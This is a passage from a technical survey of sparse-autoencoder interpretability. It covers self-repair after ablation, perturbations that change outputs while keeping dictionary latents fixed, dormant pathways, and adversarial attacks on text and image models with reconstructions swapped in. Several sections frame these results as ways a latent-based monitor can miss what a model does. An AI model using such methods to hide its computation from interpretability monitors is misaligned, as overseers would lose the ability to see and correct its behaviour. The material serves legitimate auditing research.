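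Later work found this kind of compensation well beyond one task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing one attention layer can cause another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout, which randomly disables units during training, was the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation across several model families on ordinary training text. The repair was partial and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

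It is tempting to picture a spare copy of the computation that switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They studied models judging statements true or false, and weakened the true/false signal in one or two key neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the signal and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ then follows a straight line,

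$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with negative $\gamma_r$ pushes against the answer less as the signal weakens, so part of the behaviour survives a knockout without anything having to switch on. Of 81 later directions that the key neurons could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the line, and all seven had negative slopes. A behaviour that survives a knockout may therefore have only a weak second route, or none.

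*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that in a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it. Several latents may carry the same information, and the model can read it from more than one token, so it can recover at one position what was removed at another. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the latent has no influence. Even when the behaviour does change, that is only weak evidence that it depends on that latent alone.

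### Two harmless tests

Cui and colleagues test directly for a bottleneck. They take inputs where the model shows some behaviour, zero a set of latents, add the reconstruction error back and keep the inputs where the behaviour disappears. With those latents still clamped, they run the search described in the previous section for an addition that brings the behaviour back, once without restriction and once with the clamped latents' encoder directions excluded. They measure how often the behaviour returns and how much the clamped latents move.

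One of the two tests uses Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), a benchmark from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. A probe here is a simple linear classifier trained on activations to recognise one class of text, such as biographies of nurses or reviews of one type of product. The benchmark finds the latents that matter most to each probe by scoring latent $a$ as

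$$I_a = (d_a \cdot p)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $d_a$ is its decoder direction, $p$ is the probe's weight vector and the last bracket is how much more active the latent is on texts of that class than on other texts. It zeroes the highest-scoring latents and checks whether the matching probe gets worse while the others stay accurate.

Cui and colleagues took the benchmark's own choice of latents at layer 5 of a Gemma model. A case counted if the probe recognised the class before the latents were zeroed and missed it afterwards. These are the averages over all the classes:

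| | Free search | Encoder directions barred |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suppressed signals that returned | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| Share that returned with no held latent reactivated | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Mean reactivation of held latents | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Mean drift of held latents | 0.094 | 0.039 |

The second row is the most useful for the argument because it counts only cases that meet both conditions. An unrestricted search mostly recovers the signal by slightly reactivating the held latents. Barring the search from those latents' encoder directions removes most of this reactivation, but the signal still returns about three-quarters of the time. Results ranged from 0.869 on Amazon reviews to 0.629 on one of the three sets of biographies.

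Some drift remains even though the bar should leave the held latents' scores at this layer unchanged. The clamp may cause some of it. Subtracting a latent's decoder contribution from an activation doesn't necessarily bring the latent's encoder score down to the firing threshold, so the latent can still be slightly active when the activation is re-encoded, before any search begins. If so, the drift figures overstate how far the search moved the latents.

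The other test is the name task in GPT-2 small. Cui and colleagues zeroed the latents that contribute positively to the logit difference, then perturbed the activation at the position where the model gives its answer. Zeroing the latents turned a correct, positive logit difference negative in 37 cases, and both searches made it positive again in all 37. The type of 95% confidence interval that the paper uses elsewhere would run from about 91% to 100% for this result. With the encoder directions barred, the fraction of zeroed latents that reactivated averaged 0.016, and in most cases it was zero. The name task tests behaviour more directly than the probes do, because it uses the model's own scores for the two names.

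In the paper's safety-related trials, replaying only the reconstruction-error part of the change restored the suppressed behaviour in 23 of 24 cases. The part that went through the held latents restored it in none, and the part that went through other latents restored it in 2.

### How much of the argument the tests support

Only the last of these results addresses step 3. Cui and colleagues clamped only their chosen latents, and on the two harmless tasks they didn't trace whether the behaviour came back through the error or through other latents. Those tasks therefore show that the chosen latents were not a bottleneck, but not that the full dictionary is incomplete, because the change might have been visible in the full set of latents. The 23-of-24 result is much closer to what the argument needs, but it comes from a small sample in one setting.

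The probe test is even weaker evidence about the error. In Karvonen and colleagues' original benchmark, the probe reads the SAE's output. If Cui and colleagues kept that arrangement, the error never reaches the probe, and the signal can only have come back through other latents. If their probe reads the activation with the error included, the signal can come back through the error, but for an almost trivial reason: as with any output score, a barred step can still raise the probe's score unless $p$ lies entirely in the span of the held encoder directions. If half of the squared length of $p$ lies in that span, the barred search needs a push about 1.4 times as long as the free search. A modest fall in the success rate, like the one from 0.819 to 0.749, would then be unsurprising and would have little to do with how the language model computes anything.

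Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found a separate problem with the benchmark. Running it five times on one fixed dictionary and zeroing 50 latents gave a score of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. With 500 latents zeroed, the score fell as dictionaries trained for longer, although Karvonen and colleagues had reported that it rose on average. Chanin concludes that nobody should use the benchmark to evaluate SAEs. This affects Cui and colleagues less, because they don't use the score to rank dictionaries. But if the noise comes from training the probes or picking the latents, a rerun might hold a somewhat different set of latents, and it's unclear how much the recovery rates would change.

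The name task avoids both problems because it is scored on the model's own output, but its threshold for recovery is low. A case counts as recovered if "Mary" outscores "John" by any amount, even if a third word outscores both. The count excludes cases where the clamp failed to flip the answer. That makes sense for measuring recovery, but those cases are also evidence against a bottleneck, since the behaviour survived the clamp unaided.

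The search may have supplied the restored answer itself instead of finding a route that the model already had, because it fits a separate addition to each input and always aims at the answer the model gave before the clamp. Ahmad and colleagues' result doesn't settle this, because in all 37 cases the model's own compensation had already failed to save the answer. The model might contribute through the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, in which one group of heads writes a signal at the answer position that steers the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. If the clamp had disrupted that signal, restoring it would be enough to recover the answer, because "Mary" is still available at its own place in the sentence. But the search could equally have added a push towards "Mary" directly, without using the circuit.

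A simple control would be to run the same search towards a name that never appears in the sentence. If that worked as easily, the 37 recoveries would mostly show that an added vector can steer the later layers. A single addition that worked across many sentences would be stronger evidence that the dictionary leaves out computation that matters, because it couldn't contain the answer to each sentence and would have to restore something the model then uses to find the name.

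As long as step 4 holds, the numbered argument doesn't depend on how the answer was restored, but the stronger claim that dictionaries omit computation the model itself performs does. Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from what the error does on ordinary inputs, before anyone perturbs the error.

The bottleneck standard is also very demanding. Holding a few dozen latents fixed leaves nearly all of the activation's dimensions free, so some addition will almost always change the output if its size is unlimited. The test is informative only because the addition's length is capped, and the paper measures that length in its other experiments but not in these two. A set of latents would still be useful if only very large additions could change the output while those latents were held fixed, but a recovery rate reported without the additions' sizes can't distinguish such a set from one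 where small additions are enough.

Another objection is that the clamp leaves the original error in place. Any information the error held about the right name remains after the clamp, so the search may only need to strengthen an existing signal. Dropping the error would remove any such signal, but an experimenter then couldn't tell whether the clamp or the missing error caused a lost answer. Keeping the error is fair when testing interventions that people use, but the result then applies only to clamps that pass the error through.

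Cui and colleagues claim only that a suppressed behaviour can be recovered in the settings they tested, not that every intervention on latents must fail. They note that the results depend on the dictionary and on which latents the defender selects, and that denser dictionaries, clamps across more layers or interventions trained to resist recovery might do better. Their method needs access to the model's activations and gradients, so they present it as a diagnostic and not as an attack that outsiders could use. They also ask for tests on more models, prompts, clamp strengths and dictionaries. They don't expect much from holding more latents from the same dictionary fixed, because this leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error unconstrained and can make the model worse at other things.

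## The case that such perturbations only reach unnatural states

Sceptics reject step 4 of that argument, the claim that a dictionary has to explain states built by an optimiser. They hold that text reaches only a small part of a model's activation space, and that a dictionary describes that part. The later layers compute some output for any vector they receive, so a strange output from an unusual vector may show nothing about how the model handles text.

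### What a search over free directions can produce

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much an optimiser can do when it controls activations directly. It could change the activations of the first few tokens of a text however it liked, and its goal was to make the model continue with an exact sequence of tokens that Fort had chosen in advance. The longest sequence it could force followed a simple rule,

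$$t_{\max} = \kappa f a,$$

where $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations it controlled, $f$ is the fraction of each activation's numbers it could change, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model. One token's activation was enough to dictate up to about 100 later tokens. Each dictated token used up roughly 16 to 25 of the numbers under control.

If this rule carries over to a latent-preserving search, holding 64 active latents fixed in Gemma 2 2B leaves about 97% of the dimensions free, so $f$ falls from 1 to 0.97 and the optimiser loses 3% of its reach. Choosing one name over another is also far easier than forcing 100 chosen tokens. A sceptic could therefore have predicted the 37 recoveries out of 37 in the name task without knowing anything about the dictionary. The rule is only a rough guide here, because Fort edited the activations that enter the first layer, and the rule doesn't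 account for the edit's length, which inactive latents limit because a long enough push usually makes one of them fire.

The earlier control, which runs the same search toward a name from outside the sentence, would also need the same cap on length. A second control would keep the original target but hold fixed an equal number of randomly chosen latents instead of the relevant ones. If success rates are near 100% in every run, they are uninformative, and the useful comparison is the length of the shortest push that works. With invented figures, suppose restoring "Mary" takes a push of length 5 and forcing an unrelated "Susan" takes 6. The search is then mostly steering the later layers. If "Susan" takes 30, the clamped model was already close to answering "Mary". If holding random latents requires as long a push as holding the relevant ones, the result reflects the number of latents held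 and doesn't show which ones matter.

Published work seems to contain only controls similar to these. The free and barred searches that Cui and colleagues ran measure how much the bar hinders a search, but not how easily a search could reach an arbitrary answer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) has a control of matched size, but for ordinary steering with latents. On a Gemma model, amplifying several latents together produced degenerate text in 58.3% of outputs, while random directions of the same length did so in 1.7%. So a push of that size doesn't always make the text degenerate. But the sceptic is worried about directions that an optimiser picks, and random directions are a much weaker test.

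### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention can change the output in just the expected way without touching the mechanism that normally produces it. They study subspace patching, in which an experimenter runs a model on input $B$ and overwrites the activation's component along one direction $v$ with its value from input $A$:

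$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

The argument runs as follows.

1. A patch along $v$ can only change the output if the two inputs differ along $v$ and the later layers respond to movement along $v$.
2. Two unrelated directions can supply these properties. A disconnected direction varies with the input, but the later layers ignore it. A dormant direction has the same value on every ordinary input, but the later layers would respond if it moved.
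3. Let $v$ point halfway between the two. The patch then picks up the difference along the disconnected direction and writes half of it along the dormant one.
4. The output changes as if $v$ stored the concept, although no ordinary input ever moves the dormant direction.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which is always $x$. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The inputs 5 and 1 give the activations $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching from the first into the second along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third entry. But no input produces $(3, 2, 1)$, because the second entry is always 0 and the other two are always equal.

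The same network illustrates the sceptic's case against latent-preserving perturbations. Suppose its dictionary has a single latent, with encoder direction $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ and decoder direction $(1, 0, 1)$. For every positive input $x$, the latent's value is $x$, the reconstruction is perfect and the output is a function of the code. Adding $(0, 2, 0)$ to the activation $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves the latent at 1 but raises the output from 1 to 5. The search has therefore found two activations with the same code and different outputs, even though the dictionary is complete on every positive input.

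Makelov and colleagues tested for this in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. On the name task, patching along a direction in the layer 8 MLP cut the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, while patching that MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%. At least 2,304 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model, and removing the part of the direction that lies in them reduced the cut to 13.5%. These results are close to what the argument predicts.

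Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and use the toy network to argue against the test. The test removes the part of a direction that the output weights can't read and patches along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. But the test also classifies the third entry as illusory, even though it carries the signal. Its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into an unreadable part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a readable part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching 5 into 1 along the readable part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

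This calculation leaves the readable part at its original short length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, removes the loss, although a footnote in the reply wrongly claims that this would make the loss even larger. The patch then gives 5 for both the true and the illusory direction, because this network's output weights can read only one direction and a patch along it copies the whole signal. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the true one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't tell the two apart here. The test has more chance of working in GPT-2's MLP, where the later layers can read up to 768 dimensions.

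Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that the 46.7% figure can mislead, because the logit difference can halve without changing the model's answer. This happens, for example, if an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many meaningless directions could pass such a test. This objection helps the sceptics about dictionaries, since a search that fits a separate perturbation to each prompt has the same weakness.

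Wu and colleagues would still find a well-supported dormant pathway interesting, as evidence of causal structure that the network has but doesn't normally use. More patching data won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to call such a pathway.

Later work has mostly studied how common the problem is and how to detect it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that mean-difference patching, DAS and SAE reconstructions all move activations away from their natural distribution. They call a shift harmless if it has no effect on the later layers and pernicious if it activates something that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In their example, one unit adds the first two entries of an activation, subtracts the last two, and fires if the result is positive. It is inactive on all four natural activations,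 including $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. Adding the average difference between two classes turns $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit then fires with a value of 0.5, and this alone changes the network's decision.

This suggests an easy check on any latent-preserving search, which is to look for later units that fire after the perturbation but never on ordinary text. The finding about SAE reconstructions is a problem for both sides, though, because anyone who judges a dictionary by replacing the activation with its reconstruction is also running the model on an unnatural state.

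*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of intervening on learned directions with the effect of copying the whole activation from one input to another, which involves no training. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the other parts push the output back. DAS, trained with an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect, exceeded the whole-activation effect at most sites inside the tested models. In one small model judging film reviews, intervening on a single direction in the final activation moved the answer about three times as far as switching the entire input did. Changing only the objective, so that it aimed at the effect the network itself produces, removed most of the excess.

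A search for latent-preserving perturbations also optimizes an objective, so a fair target is the margin the model had before the perturbation rather than the largest margin the search can reach. Even then, a check on the output's size can miss an illusory effect. In the toy network, patching along the illusory direction moves the output from 1 to 5, exactly as copying the whole activation does.

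### Whether any prompt produces the state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering a model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations to change its behaviour, almost surely produces activations that no prompt of a given maximum length produces. This resembles the sceptic's claim. There are finitely many such prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one of them almost surely doesn't produce any of the others. The proof covers vectors computed by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. It also covers a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token, which almost surely fails to match it at the next.

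They then tried to recover prompts from activations in three models of around a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one matches. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. When they changed it to pick the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, which doesn't produce the steered behaviour.

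The experiments support the sceptic's case better than the theorem does. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it applies to a push of one part in a million as much as to a large one. It doesn't separate states that no text comes near from states that some text almost reaches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work. In another of their tests, prompts packed with examples of the steered behaviour eventually made a model behave that way, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones. Prompts can therefore sometimes produce the same behaviour as steering without reaching the steered state, though the latents might look quite different when they do.

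### Activations that the encoder misreads

Training fits an encoder's directions, constants and thresholds to activations from ordinary text, so its latents can be badly misleading for other inputs. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) give an example in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They passed a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), averaged over 340 pairs of prompts, through a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The strongest latent had a value of 95.04, and when they passed in a vector of zeros, the same latent was strongest at 89.06. Four of the five strongest latents were the same for both vectors.

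The encoder constant $b_{\text{enc}}$ explains this. A steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the constants outweigh the dot products. Lengthening the vector doesn't help, because it is made by subtracting one prompt's activation from another, which removes the large components that ordinary activations share whatever the text is. The encoder learns constants to cancel those components. The strongest latent's constant is 86.20, which offsets a strongly negative dot product on ordinary text but has nothing to offset in a steering vector.

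Latents also can't take negative values. Of the latents that fired on the positive or negative prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones, which the vector steers away from. An accurate description of the vector would give these latents negative values, but the encoder gives them zero. Steering away from one latent can even activate another. Mayne and colleagues found a latent that fired on the negative prompts and had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a second latent that rarely fired on either kind of prompt. The steering vector pointed away from the first latent, so the second activated, and its label would have misled anyone reading it.

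The problem with negative values carries over to latent-preserving perturbations, but the problem with constants mostly does not, because the encoder reads $x + d$, which still contains the shared components, rather than $d$ alone. A silent latent's score can fall without limit, so an experimenter can push an activation far against that latent's encoder direction without changing the code, as long as the push avoids directions that affect other latents. A sceptic would object that this takes the dictionary outside the range it was built for, but movement against a direction can be ordinary content. If a model represents "less formal" as a movement away from "formal", a dictionary of non-negative latents will miss it unless it has another latent for it.

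One response is to let latents go negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a dictionary that keeps the scores largest in magnitude, which limits how far a silent latent's score can move in either direction. The paper reports better results than TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on seven probing and steering tasks across four language models. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK on one language model and one vision model, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. Mayne and colleagues proposed a simpler fix for steering vectors, encoding the two prompts' activations separately and subtracting the codes. Both encoder inputs are then ordinary activations, and the difference can be negative, but each encoding adds its own reconstruction error.

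### How faithful a dictionary needs to be

Some researchers accept that the error affects the output but doubt that every effect needs explaining. A model spreads a little probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens, and small shifts among them may be noise that a good explanation should ignore. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 90% and two irrelevant ones have 5% each. A reconstruction that changes the irrelevant two to 8% and 2% has a KL divergence of about 0.02, but the model predicts the text just as well as before. If the correct token falls to 60% and one of the others rises to 35%, the KL is about 0.27, and the reconstruction has probably lost something important. On this view, the dictionary needs to explain only the second change, and a comparison with random noise can help distinguish the two kinds.

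The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't justify dismissing the disputed perturbations, which flip a decision between two leading candidates. A small KL also isn't always a sign of noise. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL is about 0.001. Over a thousand tokens with the same shift, the model would have about a 63% chance of producing that token at least once. This hardly matters for studying how a model does grammar, but it matters a lot for checking that the model never issues a particular command, and the average KL reveals almost nothing about that risk.

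### What an audit has to cover

Each sceptical argument is persuasive about explanation, because a state that no sentence produces is a poor guide to how GPT-2 picks "Mary". An auditor, however, wants to know what the model could do without the latents showing it, so the relevant states include those that an adversary or a strange input can bring about. A pathway is dormant only relative to a particular set of inputs, and no one's set contains every prompt that users will type. An encoder that misreads unfamiliar activations is also a poor alarm in the cases where an alarm is most useful.

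Some adversaries can also reach activations more directly than through text. Fort lists systems that insert encoded documents into a model's activations, and models that do the same with images. Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit its activations freely. In these cases, a search that succeeds with every target reveals a weakness in the monitor, even if it provides little evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

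But the possibility of an attack doesn't make every vector relevant. If an attacker can only enter text, every usable dictionary would fail an audit that counts any state an optimiser can build, so the audit couldn't help the auditor decide which one to trust. Changing activations directly gives an attacker more control than changing text. In one of Fort's smallest models, with 70 million parameters, forcing a single output token took either about eight substituted input tokens or changes to about 1/24 of one token's activation.

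The dispute therefore depends on whether real inputs reach such states and whether the model uses the reconstruction error on ordinary inputs. If a real prompt or picture can change the output while the latents stay the same, the dictionary has to explain that pair of states, and the sceptic's main objection fails. If the model relies on the error when it processes ordinary text, the dictionary leaves out some of the model's computation, even if every state that an optimiser has built so far is unnatural.

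## Whether changes to real text or images can do the same

### What a decisive test needs

To settle whether real inputs can change the output while the latents stay fixed, a test has to do four things at once:

1. Change the text or image itself, and run the whole network on the result.
2. Keep every latent at a stated layer within a stated tolerance, at every token or patch position.
3. Change the output in a way that a user would notice, such as a different answer or label.
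4. Use a reconstruction swap to show that the effect passes through the error, and not through the small drift that the tolerance allows.

An experiment that meets only conditions 1 and 3 is an ordinary attack or change of wording, and the latents may fully explain the new output. An experiment that meets only conditions 1 and 2 shows that two inputs have similar codes, as they should if the model treats them alike. Without condition 4, the drift remains a possible explanation.

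Searches of recent preprints turn up no study that meets all four conditions. One may still exist, since much work on dictionaries first appears in blog posts and forum threads.

Part of the reason is probably that condition 2 is hard to meet with text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that making a prompt more specific switches off some of the latents that were already active. One possible cause is that the newly active directions together push against an old latent's encoder direction. Pushing activations along latent directions did switch off some active latents, but this didn't fully account for the losses on real prompts. An edit to a text can therefore change latents unrelated to the edit.

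### Sentence pairs that barely move the code

For text, Balogh comes closest. He borrows the idea of a blind spot from check digits, the extra digits in identity numbers that catch typing mistakes. Some mistakes, such as certain swaps of neighbouring digits, leave the check digit unchanged and go unnoticed. For a dictionary, let $G$ be the possible changes to an input, $F$ the map from inputs to codes, and $E$ the changes that matter for some task. Write $\text{Stab}(G,F)$ for the changes that leave the code the same. There is no blind spot if

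$$\text{Stab}(G, F) \cap E = \{e\},$$

where $e$ means making no change at all. This is close to the completeness condition, but it refers to a task that a person has chosen and not to the model's output. A dictionary could fail it on a distinction that the model itself ignores.

Nobody can check every input, so Balogh measures the relative movement $D$ from earlier, $\|z'-z\|/(\|z\|+\varepsilon)$, on pairs of sentences. To focus on the pairs that move the code least, he sorts the values and averages the lowest fifth:

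$$L_{20}(D) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_{(j)}, \qquad m = \lceil 0.2\,n \rceil,$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $D_{(1)}$ is the smallest value. With 50 pairs, this is the mean of the ten smallest movements.

His 600 pairs cover sixteen kinds of change. Six are general, with 50 pairs each, and ten are medical, with 30 pairs each, such as "500 mg" becoming "500 g" or metformin becoming lisinopril. He ran them through GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on one layer of each model. For the six general kinds, the code at the last token moved by these average amounts, as a fraction of its length:

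| Change | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added | 0.073 | 0.342 | 0.379 |
| Typo | 0.067 | 0.212 | 0.245 |
| Word replaced by a different one | 0.045 | 0.215 | 0.269 |
| Two words swapped | 0.043 | 0.224 | 0.302 |
| Synonym | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.199 |
| Number changed | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.111 |

Changing a number moved the code less than any other edit in all three models, including replacing a word with a synonym, which preserves the meaning. Another passage in the paper gives 0.073 for numbers in Gemma, which doesn't change the ranking. Movements were smaller still, though not zero, on pairs from real chest X-ray reports. When "left" became "right", the smallest fifth of movements averaged 0.0024 in GPT-2 and 0.0034 in Qwen. For a code of length 50, 0.0034 is a movement of 0.17. When a finding was negated, the smallest fifth averaged 0.016 and 0.030,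 respectively.

Balogh's size table leaves out the medical kinds, including drug names. For those he reports how unevenly the code responds to different pairs, using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$V = \frac{1}{2K^2\bar{D}}\sum_{i,j}|D_i - D_j|,$$

where $K$ is the number of pairs and $\bar{D}$ is their mean movement. Two pairs with movements of 0.01 and 0.03 give 0.25, and so do two pairs with movements of 0.1 and 0.3. A dictionary that barely responded to any pair could therefore score a perfect zero. Drug-name swaps scored 0.266 in GPT-2 and 0.183 in Qwen, a little below those models' averages of 0.314 and 0.239 over all sixteen kinds. So the response to drug names is no more uneven than the response to other changes, but these scores give no information about its size. (Balogh also turns this measure into a training penalty.)

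The dictionaries have unusually many active latents, which limits what the results show about exact matches. On average, about 35% of the latents in the GPT-2 dictionary are active, or roughly 1,440 for an activation of 768 numbers. Keeping them all fixed imposes more equalities than the activation has dimensions, so probably no change to the activation leaves the code exactly the same. The dictionaries for Gemma and Qwen have roughly 295 and 705 active latents, which leaves at least 2,009 and 1,343 dimensions free. Most dictionaries that people use to read models have far more latents and fewer than 100 active ones.

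### Whether a small movement hides anything

A small $D$ could mean that the dictionary missed a change in the activation, or that the activation hardly changed. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show how much the size of an edit can matter in models that read brain signals. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing one frequency band from the signal changed how often latents fired 7.33 times as much as removing a control band did. When they matched the two edits by how much each distorted the signal, the ratio fell to 1.42, and it stayed above one in only 19 of the 27 combinations. Changing "3" to "8" is a tiny edit that may barely change the activation at the last token of a sentence. Balogh therefore also divides the movement of the code by the relative movement of the activation. That ratio is more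 direct evidence of whether the dictionary lost anything, but he uses it mostly to check his training method.

His probes give a better idea of what the code loses. He trained simple classifiers to recover a distinction from either the activation or the code, and scored them with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The code moved least for numbers, yet probes on it scored 1.00 for dose values in all three models, as did probes on the activation. For negation in Qwen, the activation scored 1.00 and the code 0.85. But in a separate experiment with a newly trained dictionary for the same model, the code separated negated from plain sentences at 1.00, so the apparent loss may depend on the training run or on which sentences the test held out.

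He also split 78 negation pairs for Qwen by how far they moved the code. The probe was less confident on the 16 pairs that moved it least, with an average margin of 0.302 between the right and wrong answers, against 0.590 on the other 62. Its error rate was no higher on those 16 pairs, where it made 1 mistake, against 7 on the other 62.

This makes condition 2 harder to apply. If latents count as unchanged when they move no more than they would when a word is replaced by a synonym, then changing a number passes this test on average in all three models, even though the latents encode the number perfectly. A tolerance based only on distance is therefore too loose for the changes that matter most.

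Balogh scores Qwen's next-token predictions on pairs of sentences with different numbers, where its accuracy was 0.58 on an easy set and 0.87 on a harder one. He uses these scores to look for a weakness that his training method could fix, and doesn't connect them to how far the code moved. The model's output is not his main measure, and he doesn't run a swap.

An experimenter could still use his sentence pairs to test whether the latents or the reconstruction error carry the distinction between left and right. The experimenter would ask the model which lung the report mentions, record the codes at every position, keep the pairs whose codes differ least, and run the model again on the reconstructions. If the model can still tell left from right, the latents carried the distinction, however little they changed. If it no longer can, but still answers similar questions correctly, the error probably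 carried it.

### Attacked images with the reconstruction swapped in

Image experiments have come closer to condition 4. An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still name it correctly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images for CLIP, a vision transformer that matches pictures to text. No pixel value changed by more than 0.02. They then swapped in the reconstruction from a public dictionary with 49,152 latents, at one layer at a time. The share of images that the model classified correctly was:

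| | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Original images, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked images | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attacked images, reconstruction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Images with random noise, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

If the attack had worked only through the reconstruction error, deleting the error would have restored accuracy on the attacked images to about 0.99 at the first three layers. Accuracy there rose to 0.02 at most. Even at layer 11, deleting the error recovered only about an eighth of the clean-image accuracy at that layer. Most attacks still succeeded, so much of their effect must pass through the latents.

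There is reason to be cautious about these figures, because it isn't clear whether they came from the dictionaries for image patches or those for the class token, an extra token from which the model takes its final answer. If the swap at layer 2 replaced only the class token, the attack could have reached that token later through the patches, and the swap would have tested very little. This is less of a problem for the layer 11 result, because almost no computation remains after that layer in which the patches could affect the answer.

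The swap shows only that the change in the latents is enough to cause a mistake. The change in the error might be enough on its own too. Feeding the model the clean reconstruction plus the attacked image's error would test this. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since an attacked image counts as wrong even if the swap turned one wrong label into another.

Stevinson and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their main subject is a theory of why attacks work at all. A network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions $v_i$ overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and the directions have length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

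$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small, but an attack can activate features in combinations that make it large. In a toy network where the best attack could be calculated, the attacks an optimiser found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. If a dictionary's latents correspond to the features that interfere, an attack of this kind should be visible in the code, which fits the swap results. The paper claims only that interference is sufficient for an attack to succeed, so other attacks may work differently.

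### Attacks on language models with a dictionary inserted

The comparable result for language models points the other way. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) took six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and replaced the activations at one middle layer with a sparse dictionary's reconstruction. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded when an attack added optimised text to them. The median success rate across the six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05% with one attack method and from 19.35% to 9.7% with another.

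This is a swap test only if the error was deleted from attacks that already worked on the plain model. In that case, the result would suggest that most of an attack's effect passes through the error. The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the setup. According to the main text, each attack was optimised against the model it was tested on, but a figure caption presents the same numbers as attacks carried over from the plain model.

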